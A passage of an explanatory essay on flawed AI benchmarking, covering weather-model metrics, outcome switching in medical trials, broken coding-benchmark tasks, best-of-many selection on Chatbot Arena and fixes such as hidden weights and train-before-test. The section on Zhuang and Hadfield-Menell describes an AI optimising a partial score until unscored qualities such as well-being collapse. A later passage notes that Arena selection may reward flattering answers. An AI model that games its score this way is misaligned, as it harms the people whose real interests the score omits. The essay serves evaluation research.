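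The choice of rainfall metric changes the ranking. HRES is the most skilful model by SEEPS, ahead of blurrier forecasts such as the ensemble mean, but Google Research found the opposite order by RMSE. A reader with both scores can suspect that blurring explains the low RMSE, but the headline table has only SEEPS. RMSE and other measures are on the website, and some models lack scores for quantities they don't predict.

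Google Research warns on the WeatherBench 2 website that the headline scores are incomplete, and the benchmark's designers write in their paper that no set of metrics will ever fully describe a good forecast. For example, none of the probabilistic scores focuses on extreme weather. The designers therefore want people to use WeatherBench 2 to compare models on different aspects, not as a single leaderboard.

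The protocols proposed by Aitken and colleagues in October 2026 are stricter. Developers may promote an unusual metric that suits a particular decision by farmers, but they must also publish all the standard ones. For yes-or-no forecasts, these are the full table of hits, misses and false alarms. For probabilities of a yes-or-no event, they include the Brier score (the mean squared error of the probabilities) and a check of reliability. Developers should also report how often the event occurs and how uncertain the scores are.

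One protocol covers changes to how an event is defined. For example, if a dry spell is defined as ten days with less than 5 mm of rain, a developer who gets a poor score could try 4 mm or eight days instead. Such a change may be justified, so the protocol allows it if the developer explains it and publishes every metric under both the old and new definitions.

In medicine, a trial's result can depend heavily on how its outcome is defined. *Outcome Reporting Bias in Randomized Clinical Trials* (Prieto, Ucci and colleagues, 2026) describes a reanalysis of one trial under eight definitions of bleeding. The odds of bleeding in one group were 0.23 times those in the other under one definition, and 0.94 times, or nearly equal, under another. The p-values ranged from below 0.001 to 0.89. The reanalysis did not show that the original researchers had picked a favourable definition, but a reader who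 saw only one result could not have known how much it depended on the definition.

Aitken and colleagues offer their protocols, which are not yet binding, as a starting point for discussion. They also want developers to disclose how many models they considered before choosing one, a number that a table of final scores does not show.

Reporting every score is little help if the test is faulty. Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, demands "no leaderboard without an audit trail". His main example is SWE-bench Verified, which gives a language model real bug reports from software projects and runs each project's own tests on the model's repairs. OpenAI released it in August 2024 as a more reliable subset of an older benchmark, but withdrew support in February 2026 in *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Some tests rejected correct repairs for lacking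 a detail that the task never mentioned, and some tasks had leaked into training data.

OpenAI recommended a successor, SWE-Bench Pro, where the best score on public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (2026) estimated that about 30% of those tasks were broken, and the company retracted its recommendation. If exactly 30 of 100 tasks are broken and a model passes 80, it must have passed at least ten broken ones, perhaps by luck or because it had seen the solutions in training. Its score on the 70 sound tasks could be anything from 71% to 100%.

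Ganhotra would therefore require a second score on the cleaner part of a benchmark. The audit trail should also record what human reviewers found and removed, which unstated requirements the tests assume, and what the organisers did about leaks. He points out that OpenAI published the conclusion of its audits but not the labels for individual tasks, so outsiders cannot calculate the second score. He wants the same standard for companies' internal benchmarks, which outsiders cannot check. Such an audit could also have exposed the false collisions in the traffic recordings.

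### Do people obey such rules?

Medicine has tried a similar rule. Since 2005, leading medical journals have required researchers to register a clinical trial before it starts. Researchers must list the outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year, and identify the primary outcome, which is the basis for the main conclusion. Under CONSORT, a widely endorsed reporting guideline, they should report all of these outcomes and explain any changes to them.

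In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether five prominent journals followed this guideline. They compared the results of all 67 trials that the journals published over six weeks in late 2015 with the outcomes listed before each trial began. They took those outcomes from the trial's original protocol if it was public, and otherwise from its registry entry. They counted a change as correct reporting if the trial's researchers had declared it.

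The published papers correctly reported 76% of the 97 primary outcomes and 55% of the 818 secondary ones. They also included 365 undeclared new outcomes, an average of 5.4 per trial. Only nine trials had no discrepancies. The team wrote to the journals about the other 58, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The New England Journal of Medicine and JAMA rejected all 31 they received.

Both of those journals replied that they lacked the space to print every outcome, although the trials had reported several unregistered outcomes on average. The New England Journal of Medicine added that interested readers could compare the documents themselves, which had taken Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours per trial.

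The 87% failure rate exaggerates the problem somewhat, because a trial failed if even one outcome was missing, and trials averaged about 12 secondary outcomes. JAMA also argued that researchers need not report all secondary outcomes in one paper. Missing primary outcomes are harder to excuse, and 13 of the 67 trials had at least one.

Newer audits find that the rule is still widely broken. In *Prevalence of Prospective Registration and Primary Outcome Discrepancies*, Cristea, Naudet and colleagues examined a random sample of 130 trials published in 2024. Researchers had registered 69 of them (53%) in advance, up from 21% in an earlier analysis of trials published between 2005 and 2017. However, 24 of those 69 had substantial changes to their primary outcomes. Only 37 of the 130 trials (28%) were both registered in advance and reported without a substantial change to their primary outcomes.

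In *Impact of ICMJE Trial Registration Policy at 20 Years*, Nelson, Tse and colleagues studied 434 articles from 2024 and found that 83% gave a registration number. Of the 100 registered trials they examined more closely, 23% had registered late, and 18.5% of the published primary outcomes did not match the registry. They concluded that little had changed in ten years.

Not every mismatch is an attempt to mislead. *Estimating the prevalence of discrepancies between study registrations and publications* (2023) combined 89 earlier audits and estimated that 29% to 37% of studies had a primary outcome discrepancy, but many of the audits didn't record whether the researchers had disclosed the change. *Outcome switching in cohort studies of interventions* covers 124 registered studies that compared treatments without assigning them at random. Outcomes had changed in 60 of them, and only two gave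 an explanation. More worryingly, of the 57 studies where it was possible to judge, 44 had changed their outcomes in a way that favoured statistically significant results.

A reader can also miss a change by checking only the latest registry entry. *Frequency of multiple changes to prespecified primary outcomes of clinical trials* reports on 292 trials at German university hospitals. In 41 of them, the published outcomes matched the latest entry, but the researchers had altered that entry after the trial began. Readers can see such changes in a registry that keeps dated versions, and a dated record would let them see changes to a benchmark too.

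However, only a third of the 676 peer reviewers surveyed in *Use of Trial Register Information during the Peer Review Process* had examined a trial's registered information, although most of those who found discrepancies mentioned them. In a later trial, sending reviewers the information had no measurable effect. *Discrepancy review* (2022) tried giving one reviewer the sole job of comparing the manuscript with its registration. Authors dealt with most of the comments, but the study covered only 21 manuscripts and was meant to test whether the method was practical.

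Benchmark organisers, unlike medical journals, can ask developers for the forecasts and compute every score themselves, so developers can't leave one out. When companies test their own models and choose which results to publish, outsiders have to check those results much as Goldacre and colleagues checked the trials, and they may not have a registered list to check them against.

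## What can a full report of every metric miss?

If every developer obeys the rule and the organisers compute all the scores themselves from the submitted forecasts, the table will be complete and accurate. But it will still cover only the qualities that someone thought of and knew how to measure.

### What happens to a quality that nobody scores

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this problem mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but a machine optimises a score that depends on only some of them. Once the limited resources are fully used, more of one attribute means less of another.

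Their example is a service that recommends content. Its designers care about ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the true value is the sum of the four. Diversity and well-being are hard to measure, so the score is just revenue plus engagement. The squares of the four attributes can add up to at most 100. Suppose the service starts with plenty of diversity and well-being:

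| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Score | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Partway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Highest score | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Optimisation helps at first, because a small loss of diversity brings a large gain in revenue. The true value peaks at 20 and then falls below its starting point, while the score keeps rising. A full report of both measured attributes would show improvement throughout.

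Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimisation settles on a final state, every unscored attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an unscored attribute such as diversity were still above its minimum, the machine could reduce it a little to gain more revenue, so the optimisation would not have settled.

In the example, the damage is limited because diversity and well-being stop at zero. A second theorem covers attributes that can fall much further. It assumes that, for every level of true value, the set of states that are within the resource limits and at least that good is bounded. Roughly, this means that going too far in any direction either exceeds the resource limits or gives a bad result. This is typically true when each extra unit of an attribute adds less value than the last one or uses more resources. If some unscored attribute can also fall far enough, fully optimising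 the score will push the true value down to any given level. This holds whichever attributes are scored, as long as at least one is left out.

The theorem doesn't apply if the set is unbounded. This happens when two attributes always trade one for one and are equally valuable, because the machine can exchange one for the other forever without changing the total. The theorem also fails if the machine cannot change the unscored attributes, or if people revise the score often enough. It describes optimisation carried to the end, and in the example, stopping partway would give the best possible result.

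Weather models have probably not reached the limit of what optimization can achieve. A developer with a better network or better data can still improve scored and unscored qualities together. FGN, for example, beat GenCast on a measure relevant to tropical cyclones that FGN's loss did not include. The theorem is therefore a reason to worry about optimizing a fixed list of metrics to the limit, but it doesn't show whether improving a particular model's scores made its unscored qualities worse.

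### Effort goes where the reward is

Developers also have limited time. In 1991, the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed how an employer should pay someone who has several tasks, when some results are easier to measure than others.

In a simple version, the employee has two tasks and finds them equally tiring per hour. The employer pays *a* for each hour's worth of results on the first task and *b* on the second. The employee keeps adding hours to a task until the pay for another hour is no longer worth the effort. Because the tasks are equally tiring, the employee will work on both only if *a* = *b*. If nobody can measure the second task, *b* is zero, and any positive *a* draws all the effort to the first. Holmström and Milgrom's well-known example is paying teachers by their pupils' test scores, which could lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.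 A fixed salary may work better if the teachers are willing to do a reasonable amount of work without a bonus.

This argument applies even to metrics in the table. If sponsors and journalists look only at the headline score, the other columns have a b close to zero, and developers have little reason to work on them. The neglected qualities may well be the important ones because, as Manheim points out, what is easy to measure is rarely what matters.

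### Record-breaking weather

Few score tables for weather models report performance on record-breaking weather separately. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) checked whether the AI models that lead on average error also lead on records. For every land location outside Antarctica, they found the highest and lowest temperature and the strongest wind for each calendar month from 1979 to 2017, roughly the period on which the AI models had trained. They then collected every case in 2020 that broke one of these records. This gave 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records, though a single heatwave can set records at many neighbouring points.

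Over the whole year, the AI models GraphCast and Fuxi had lower temperature errors than the physics-based HRES at most lead times, and they and Pangu-Weather did better on wind. For record-breaking heat, cold and wind, however, HRES had the lowest error at almost every lead time. The AI models predicted too few records and underestimated their severity. Their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather beat the old record, as if the forecasts had a soft upper limit.

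A yearly average can't reveal this. The study covers 244,450 locations twice a day, and heat records make up about 0.09% of those cases. Even if a model's squared error were ten times as large on the records as on the other cases, its mean squared error for the year would rise by only 0.8%.

Adding a column for the error on record days would favour models that exaggerate, as the "extremist" forecaster showed, because those days are chosen by what happened. Zhang and colleagues knew this and also ran tests that count false alarms. HRES scored best on those too.

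Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, object that the comparison used two different kinds of forecast. The AI models, trained on squared error, give a smoothed average, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome. They found the same difference within the European Centre's own physics-based system. On record days, HRES forecast higher temperatures than the mean of the centre's ensemble in more than 80% of cases. It therefore had a much lower error, but this is little evidence that HRES has better physics than the ensemble.

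They therefore compared ensembles with ensembles, using heat records from 2022. WeatherGen and WeatherNext2 are operational versions of GenCast and FGN.

| Ensemble | Improvement in Brier score for record heat, three days ahead | Records hotter than every member |
|---|---|---|
| European Centre, physics-based | baseline | 39–45% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| WeatherNext2 | 24% | 9–17% |

The last column gives the range over forecasts from 12 hours to five days ahead. Zhang and colleagues had expected probabilistic AI models to have similar trouble with records, because these models learn from the same history. The results are good evidence that they were wrong about heat. But Wessel and colleagues studied one variable in one year, with no cold or wind records, and they don't rule out that AI models struggle far outside their training data.

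The result also depends on which weather record the forecasts are scored against. For 2022, the ERA5 reconstruction contains 622,799 heat records and the starting conditions of HRES contain 795,818, but only 317,268 appear in both. The figures in the table use the HRES starting conditions. When Wessel and colleagues used ERA5 instead, the physics-based ensemble had the better Brier score for records three days ahead, though not at three and a half days. When they used measurements from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models again did better, by 7% to 10% at three days and 16% to 19% at three and a half.

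So the yearly averages hid a weakness of single AI forecasts, and adding the obvious extra column made this look like a weakness of AI models in general. To interpret the averages or the extra column, a reader had to know what the developers had trained each model to produce.

### When metrics make the same mistakes

Reporting more metrics also helps less if the metrics share a flaw. The best experiments on this come from machine translation, where developers use the same neural networks to grade translations and to improve their systems, for example by generating many translations of a sentence and keeping the one with the highest grade.

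Kovacs, Deutsch and Freitag (2024), in *Mitigating Metric Bias in Minimum Bayes Risk Decoding*, tested what this does to the other metrics. Gemini 1.0 Pro, a Google language model, produced 128 translations of each sentence, and one metric at a time picked the winner. They compared the winners with the model's ordinary output, in which it takes the most probable word at each step. These are some of the average scores when MetricX-QE, a neural metric, did the picking:

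| Metric | Ordinary output | Picked by MetricX-QE |
|---|---|---|
| MetricX-QE (lower is better) | 1.16 | 0.35 |
| MetricX (lower is better) | 1.58 | 0.90 |
| XCOMET-XXL | 82.3 | 84.4 |
| CometKiwi23-XXL | 76.8 | 78.3 |
| BLEURT | 77.3 | 75.6 |
| chrF | 57.2 | 49.3 |

The MetricX-QE score was bound to improve, since that metric was used to pick the translations. Scores on six other neural metrics, three of which are in the table, also improved. But human raters, who marked the errors in 400 passages for each of six language pairs, found the picked translations worse than the ordinary ones. In general, picking translations with a single metric brought no improvement that people could see.

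In one Chinese passage, a seller says an order hasn't gone out yet but can ship in the afternoon. MetricX and XCOMET-XXL both picked a fluent translation in which the seller doesn't have the item in stock. Anyone who used one of these metrics to check the other would have missed the mistake.

A simple model shows how much a shared flaw can mislead. Write two scores as

M₁ = G + S + ε₁ and M₂ = G + S + ε₂,

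where G is the true quality, S is a flaw that both metrics reward, and ε₁ and ε₂ are their separate errors. Suppose all four parts are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. If a developer picks a model because its M₁ is 3 points above average, its M₂ will on average be 2 points above average and its quality only 1 point. A reader who treats M₂ as an independent check will think the model is twice as much better as it really is. Averaging a hundred such metrics would nearly eliminate the separate errors but leave S, so about half of the lead would still be false.

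The drops in BLEURT and chrF in the table above are a warning. However, chrF only counts matching strings of letters, and experts normally trust it less than the neural metrics. *Adding Chocolate to MINT* (Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues, 2025) found that chrF agreed much less well with human rankings of translation systems. A reader could reasonably have ignored the drop in chrF.

Pombal and colleagues call this problem metric interference and give an example from a 2024 translation competition. One system, which had used a metric called COMET to choose its translations, came first in all 11 language pairs according to the automatic metrics, but not according to human judges. The organisers' preliminary ranking averaged two other metrics, so leaving out COMET was not enough to correct the ranking.

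An improvement across several metrics can be real. Pombal and colleagues also used metrics to choose training data, which affects the output less directly than choosing the translations. A small model trained on the 80,000 examples that CometKiwi rated highest beat a model trained on random examples according to all nine metrics, including chrF. The researchers think this gain is real, although interference makes it hard to tell which metric selects the best data.

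A developer can also optimise many metrics whose flaws differ. Kovacs and colleagues ranked the 128 candidates on each metric in a mixed set and chose the one with the best average rank. The raters judged this method the best overall and significantly better than ordinary output. In the simple model, averaging works when the errors are in ε but not when they are in S.

*Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026) analyses the scores of 16 AI agents on more than 50 benchmarks and finds that a single underlying factor accounts for 67.1% of the variation between benchmark scores. That factor could be real general ability, or partly a shared flaw, such as a format that suits some agents better than others. It is hard to tell which from a table of scores. In either case, scores on 50 benchmarks provide much less evidence than 50 independent measurements would.

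### The best of 27

A full-reporting rule covers every model that a developer submits. It says nothing about the models that the developer tried and dropped.

Chatbot Arena, launched in 2023, became the best-known ranking of language models. Users type a request, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores, on a scale where a 100-point lead means winning about 64% of the votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) sampled these contests from January to March 2025 and found that some companies were testing many unreleased versions at once. Google tested 10, and Meta tested 27 before releasing its Llama 4 models, or 43 including those on a separate ranking for models that handle images. The companies didn't have to release these versions, and the site published scores only for the ones they did.

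Suppose Meta's 27 versions were all equally good. Each score is then the same true level plus random error. The chance that one score is less than two standard errors too high is 0.9772, so the chance that this is true of all 27 is

0.9772²⁷ = 0.54.

That leaves a 46% chance that at least one score is more than two standard errors too high. Averaging over all the values that the highest score could take gives its expected error:

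| Equally good versions tested | Expected error of the best score, in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 5 | 1.16 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 27 | 2.00 |
| 50 | 2.25 |

A company that tests 27 versions of a model and publishes only the best result can expect a score two standard errors above the truth, without improving anything. Publishing every metric for the winning version would not help, because readers still wouldn't see the results for the other 26. If the metrics share random errors, for instance because they come from the same test cases, many of the winner's scores will be too high.

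Singh and colleagues tried this on the real site. They entered two identical copies of a model under different names, and the copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site, and they disclose this.

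LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that any company may test as many versions as the site has room for, and that its policy on unreleased models has been public since March 2024. It also correctly points out that the difference between the identical copies' scores is within the stated margins of error, which were about 20 points either way for each score. But picking the highest-scoring version takes advantage of such differences.

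The more important dispute is about the size of the effect. Singh and colleagues simulated it, but their paper is inconsistent. It reports a gain of about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. *Feedback on Figure 7*, a technical note from the operators, argues that the simulation mixes up luck with real differences between versions, and that the result depends entirely on how much variation the researchers assumed. The operators' own simulation, which used data from the site and identical versions, gave a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each.

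A rough calculation supports the operators. With 3,000 votes each against equally strong opponents, the standard error is about 6 points, so the best of 27 identical versions would score about 13 points too high, equivalent to winning 52% of the votes instead of 50%. The released model then collects new votes that played no part in its selection, and after 9,000 of them the excess would fall to about 3 points. A lucky score can therefore move a model up several places at launch, when it gets the most publicity, but the advantage shrinks as votes accumulate.

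LMArena says that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. If 27 versions of a model really differ, a company that releases the best of them may well release a better model than it would have otherwise. But it is choosing the version that Arena users liked most. If those users prefer longer or more flattering answers, the company will have selected for that too, and the same version will win again when similar users cast new votes.

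Private tests also give companies training data, because each version receives requests from real users. In an experiment by Singh and colleagues, raising the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70% increased its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena replies that ArenaHard has only 500 fixed requests and an AI judge, so the gain need not carry over to the Arena. That is a fair objection to the figure, but two companies can still appear side by side in the same table when one had access to more Arena data.

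Singh and colleagues want LMArena to publish every score permanently, including those of private versions, and to allow each company perhaps three private versions at a time. LMArena promised less. If a company has tested more than 10 versions in parallel, the site will mark the released model's score as provisional until it has 2,000 fresh votes. The fresh votes correct for a lucky score, but readers still wouldn't see the scores of the discarded versions. The programmer Simon Willison considers those scores valuable because they would show how reliably a company builds good models.

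### Turning a table into a ranking

Even when a table has none of these faults, most readers want to know which model is best. To answer that, they or the organisers must combine the columns.

A common method is to rank the models on each task and average the ranks. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks out of three. With only these two models in the table, A has an average rank of 1.33 and B has 1.67, so A wins. Now two more models enter:

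| Model | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 4 | 2.00 |
| B | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1.67 |
| C | 3 | 4 | 2 | 3.00 |
| D | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3.33 |

B is now first, although neither A nor B has changed. C and D are worse than B on every task, but they push A down the ranking on the third task. B's developer could have entered them, as weaker versions of B, to put B first. In that case, a rule that every version must appear in the table would help the developer, unless the organisers leave such versions out of the ranking.

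A model's average raw score doesn't depend on the other models, but it does depend on the scale used for each task. If model A scores 70 and 50 on two tasks and model B scores 60 and 58, A has the higher average, 60 to 59. If the organisers mark the second task out of 200 instead of 100, the averages become 85 and 88, and B wins.

In 2024, Guanhua Zhang and Moritz Hardt compared multi-task benchmarks to elections in which the tasks are the voters and the models are the candidates. Arrow's theorem about voting implies that, under any reasonable method of combining rankings, adding an irrelevant candidate can change how the others rank. In the existing benchmarks they examined, Zhang and Hardt found that the more the tasks' rankings of the models differed, the more easily a trivial change altered the overall ranking.

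This makes it harder to fix the other problems by adding columns. The more a new metric differs from the old ones, the more readers learn from it, but the more arbitrary the overall ranking becomes. The trade-off affects only the overall ranking, so someone who needs forecasts of record heat can look at that column and ignore the rest. Hardt thinks that benchmarks are broken but can be fixed, according to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026).

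### Disclosing how the scores came about

A complete table of metrics doesn't show how many versions of a model a company tested before entering one. Suppose two companies have identical rows, in which each company's model leads the same rival by 15 Arena points and each score has a standard error of 6 points. One company entered its only model, while the other tested 27 equally good versions and entered the one with the highest score. For the first company, 15 points is a fair estimate of the real lead, but for the second, a fair estimate is about 3 points, after subtracting about 12 for expected luck.

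Which metric the developers optimised matters as much as how many versions they tried. Pombal and colleagues developed a correction for metric interference. It uses systems that did not optimise COMET to estimate how COMET scores normally relate to other metrics, then predicts what the affected system's COMET score would have been without the interference. Among the strongest systems in the 2024 competition, the correction raised agreement with human rankings slightly, from 0.678 to 0.685, where 1 is perfect. Averaging the other metrics gave 0.648. Across all systems, the correction made no difference. It can be used only if the developers reveal which metric they optimised. Climate scientists have asked modelling groups to publish their tuning targets for a similar reason.

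The number of versions gives only a rough idea of how much luck to allow for. It isn't obvious what counts as a version, since a single training run can produce hundreds of saved copies of a network. Similar copies also tend to get the same test cases right or wrong, so on a fixed test the best of 27 may gain much less than two standard errors from luck. These disclosures also don't reveal a fault that nobody has looked for. A company could publish every version, score and training target and still not know how its ensemble forecasts handle record cold.

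## Which other safeguards work, and what do they cost?

Disclosure shows readers how developers obtained their scores, but it doesn't stop developers from tuning to those scores. Organisers can go further by hiding part of the test, by giving every model the same tuning, or by testing models in conditions that nobody has tuned to.

### Hiding the weights

Developers can't tune to a metric they don't know about. Even a known metric can serve as a check if nobody has used it in training or selection. In the medical checklist experiment, the doctors' criteria were held out in this way, and the damage showed up in the scores on them. But competition organisers can't see what entrants tuned to, so they may prefer to keep part of the scoring secret.

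Jeremy Bentham recommended secrecy for civil service examinations in 1830, because candidates who don't know which parts of a subject will come up have to study all of it. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, work out when secrecy is worthwhile. They start from Holmström and Milgrom's model of an employee with two tasks, and add that the employee finds one task less tiring but the employer doesn't know which. Whatever weights the employer announces for the two tasks, some employees will then neglect one of them. Letting employees choose from a menu of pay formulas doesn't help.

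Now suppose the employer announces two formulas and tosses a coin to choose between them. One pays 0.8 per hour on the first task and 0.2 on the second, and the other reverses these rates. The employee must divide ten hours between the tasks before learning the result.

| Hours on each task | Pay if the first task counts more | Pay if the second counts more |
|---|---|---|
| 10 and 0 | 8.0 | 2.0 |
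| 6 and 4 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| 5 and 5 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The average pay is 5 in every row, so an employee who dislikes risk will divide the hours fairly evenly. One who slightly prefers the first task might spend six hours on it and four on the other. That split still leaves some risk, so the employer has to offer higher wages to compensate. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent scheme always gets the same total effort with less risk. Secrecy is therefore worth its cost only if the employer cares enough about balance, the employee knows something the employer doesn't, and the employee dislikes risk enough to work on both tasks.

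The last condition is doubtful for leaderboards, because a developer may welcome risk if only first place brings publicity. Suppose several balanced rivals all score 5, while a specialist is equally likely to score 8 or 2, depending on the hidden weights. The specialist then has an even chance of winning outright. In such cases, hidden weights could encourage developers to gamble on one metric.

Evidence from practice mostly shows that transparency encourages gaming, not that secrecy prevents it. U.S. News published the weights of its law school ranking, including 25% for selectivity and 20% for graduates' employment. Some schools admitted fewer full-time students to raise their median test scores, and some created jobs for their own graduates. U.S. News later announced that it would no longer fully disclose its method.

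Secrecy also keeps developers from knowing in advance how they will be judged, and Patton's reason for naming one loss in advance was to give them that notice. Outsiders can't check a secret metric for faults, whereas Cornelisse found the false collisions in Waymo's traffic data because the recordings were public. Secrecy also becomes less effective over time, because developers can infer something about the scoring from every published result. Waymo's yearly revisions have a similar effect to secrecy, since nobody can tune to next year's formula.

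A sensible compromise is to publish the possible metrics beforehand, hide only their weights, and release the weights and all the results after the deadline. This resembles the coin toss, where the employee knows both formulas but not which one will apply.

### Giving every forecast the same correction

Organisers can also make tuning pointless by doing it for everyone. Tilmann Gneiting and colleagues propose a way to do this for single-valued weather forecasts in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output*. For each model, place and lead time, the method works as follows:

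1. It pairs every forecast with what happened.
2. It replaces each forecast with a probability distribution, chosen to make the average CRPS as low as possible. The only condition is that a higher forecast must never receive a lower distribution.
3. The resulting average CRPS, called the potential CRPS, is the model's score.

Suppose a model forecasts 11, 12, 13 and 14 degrees on four days, and the observed temperatures are 12, 10, 15 and 18. The first two observations are in the wrong order, so the method gives both days an equal chance of 10 and 12 degrees, and each day has a CRPS of 0.5. The other two are in the right order, so the method assigns them 15 and 18 degrees, and each has a CRPS of 0, which makes the average over the four days 0.25.

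A damped version of the model that forecasts 12.0, 12.2, 12.4 and 12.6 degrees gains nothing. It also gets 0.25, because only the order of the forecasts matters. The method fits its correction to the same days that it scores, so four days are far too few, as the two perfect scores show. Gneiting and colleagues use about 730 forecasts per location.

A test of the method used 10,000 simulated cases and four forecasts that contain the same information. The first forecast is an index of the weather state. The other three convert that index into the mean, the median and the 90th percentile of the possible outcomes, respectively.

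| Forecast | RMSE | Mean absolute error | Score for 90th percentiles | Potential CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Index | 10.00 | 6.21 | 5.27 | 3.52 |
| Mean | 7.58 | 5.09 | 2.58 | 3.52 |
| Median | 7.75 | 5.00 | 3.08 | 3.52 |
| 90th percentile | 12.46 | 9.79 | 1.43 | 3.52 |

Lower is better in every column. Each of the last three forecasts has the best result on the score that suits it, and all four tie after the correction. The table also shows that a secret metric could be unfair, since a forecaster who guessed the wrong metric would look much worse than an equally well-informed rival.

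Gneiting and colleagues compared GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and HRES on pressure, temperature and wind near the surface, starting all three models from the same analysis of the atmosphere. After the correction, GraphCast was still the best on all 15 combinations of variable and lead time, which is further evidence that its lead did not come only from damping. Pangu-Weather generally beat HRES on pressure and wind but lost to it on temperature.

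But the correction doesn't remove the benefit of averaging over possible outcomes. In the earlier example of a perfect ensemble, a single member had a correlation of 0.6 with the weather and the ensemble mean had 0.77. If errors are normal, the corrected CRPS is proportional to √(1 − r²), which is 0.80 for the member and 0.63 for the mean. A single run of a perfect simulator would therefore score 26% worse than the average of many runs. GraphCast's training gave it part of the benefit of averaging, which may be why it leads here but only tied in the lagged-ensemble test.

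### A reversal on record-breaking weather

HRES had predicted the record-breaking heat, cold and wind of 2020 better than the AI models. *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) applied the same correction to the forecasts for that year before scoring them with the threshold-weighted CRPS. GraphCast then beat HRES on monthly records for every variable and lead time tested.

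Both results can be right. If a model forecasts 36 degrees whenever the temperature is about to reach a record 40, its raw forecasts are 4 degrees too low, and a service that issues warnings at 38 degrees would never issue one. But 36 degrees from this model reliably means 40, so the correction recovers the right temperature. A comparison of raw forecasts includes the 4-degree error.

The new ranking is less certain at short lead times. In the main comparison, the AI models started from ERA5, and Biegert and colleagues scored all the models against ERA5, which may favour the AI models. They also describe a parallel study of records in 2022, in which researchers started every model from the same analysis and scored them all against it. After correction, HRES was best at short lead times but no longer consistently ahead at longer ones. The AI models tended to miss records, while HRES tended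 to give false alarms.

The potential CRPS measures how good a forecast could be once corrected, so it misleads anyone who uses the forecast uncorrected. Many weather services do correct forecasts before publishing them. In *Post-processing improves accuracy of Artificial Intelligence weather forecasts*, Trotta, Johnson and colleagues (2025) ran AIFS, HRES and the European Centre's ensemble through the existing correction system of Australia's Bureau of Meteorology. The system learned only from the previous 30 days of forecasts, so it couldn't see the weather it would be scored on. They checked the results against 569 weather stations over about 16 weeks.

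In the first few days, the three corrected forecasts were about equally accurate. After that, AIFS was clearly more accurate than HRES for temperature and humidity (measured as dew point), and the gap grew over time. The correction system needed no changes to handle an AI model, which suggests that correcting one takes little extra work for services that already correct their forecasts. Adding AIFS to a blend of the other two improved the blend, even where AIFS was not the most accurate of the three.

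Neither method makes a forecast map realistic as a whole. The potential CRPS, like the ordinary CRPS, can't detect when a map's winds and pressures are inconsistent with each other.

### Giving every language model the same practice

Language models have a similar problem, since some developers train on material that resembles a benchmark and others don't. A weaker model trained on such material can rank above a stronger one that wasn't. Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, give every model the same fine-tuning on a benchmark's own training examples before testing it. The LM-Harmony leaderboard uses this method.

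The method removes the advantage because practice has diminishing returns. A model already trained on the format and style of the questions gains little from more examples, while an unprepared model may gain a lot. The remaining difference should depend more on what the models can learn than on their earlier practice.

*Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* covers 61 models and 24 benchmarks. According to a summary of the paper, the average agreement between the benchmarks' rankings, measured by Kendall's tau, rose from 0.52 to 0.76. If there are no ties, two benchmarks put a pair of models in the same order 88% of the time on average, up from 76%. More agreement makes an overall ranking less arbitrary, but it doesn't prove that the ranking is accurate, because benchmarks can share a flaw.

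Fine-tuning requires training examples, which some benchmarks lack. In *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, Wang and Heckel (2026) avoid the need for a training set by training each model on one example and then using reinforcement learning on the remaining questions. After this training, the models' rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, were much more alike.

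Wang and Heckel also compared base models with versions that developers had fine-tuned for reasoning. After the adjustment, the gap in their scores largely disappeared. They conclude that many reported gains in reasoning are gains in familiarity with the task. The base models may instead have quickly learned something useful that the fine-tuned ones already had. Either way, a large gap on the original benchmark is weak evidence of a lasting difference.

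Ranking models after giving each the same fine-tuning is more useful to a company that wants to adapt a model to its own data. Someone who will use the model unchanged needs the ordinary score, and Zhang and colleagues agree that direct testing remains useful for that purpose. The method is also expensive. Fine-tuning 61 models for each of 24 benchmarks takes 1,464 training runs, and organisers need enough access to each model to train it. It probably doesn't help against leaked answers, since fine-tuning won't remove test answers that a model has already memorised.

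### Later years and warmer seas

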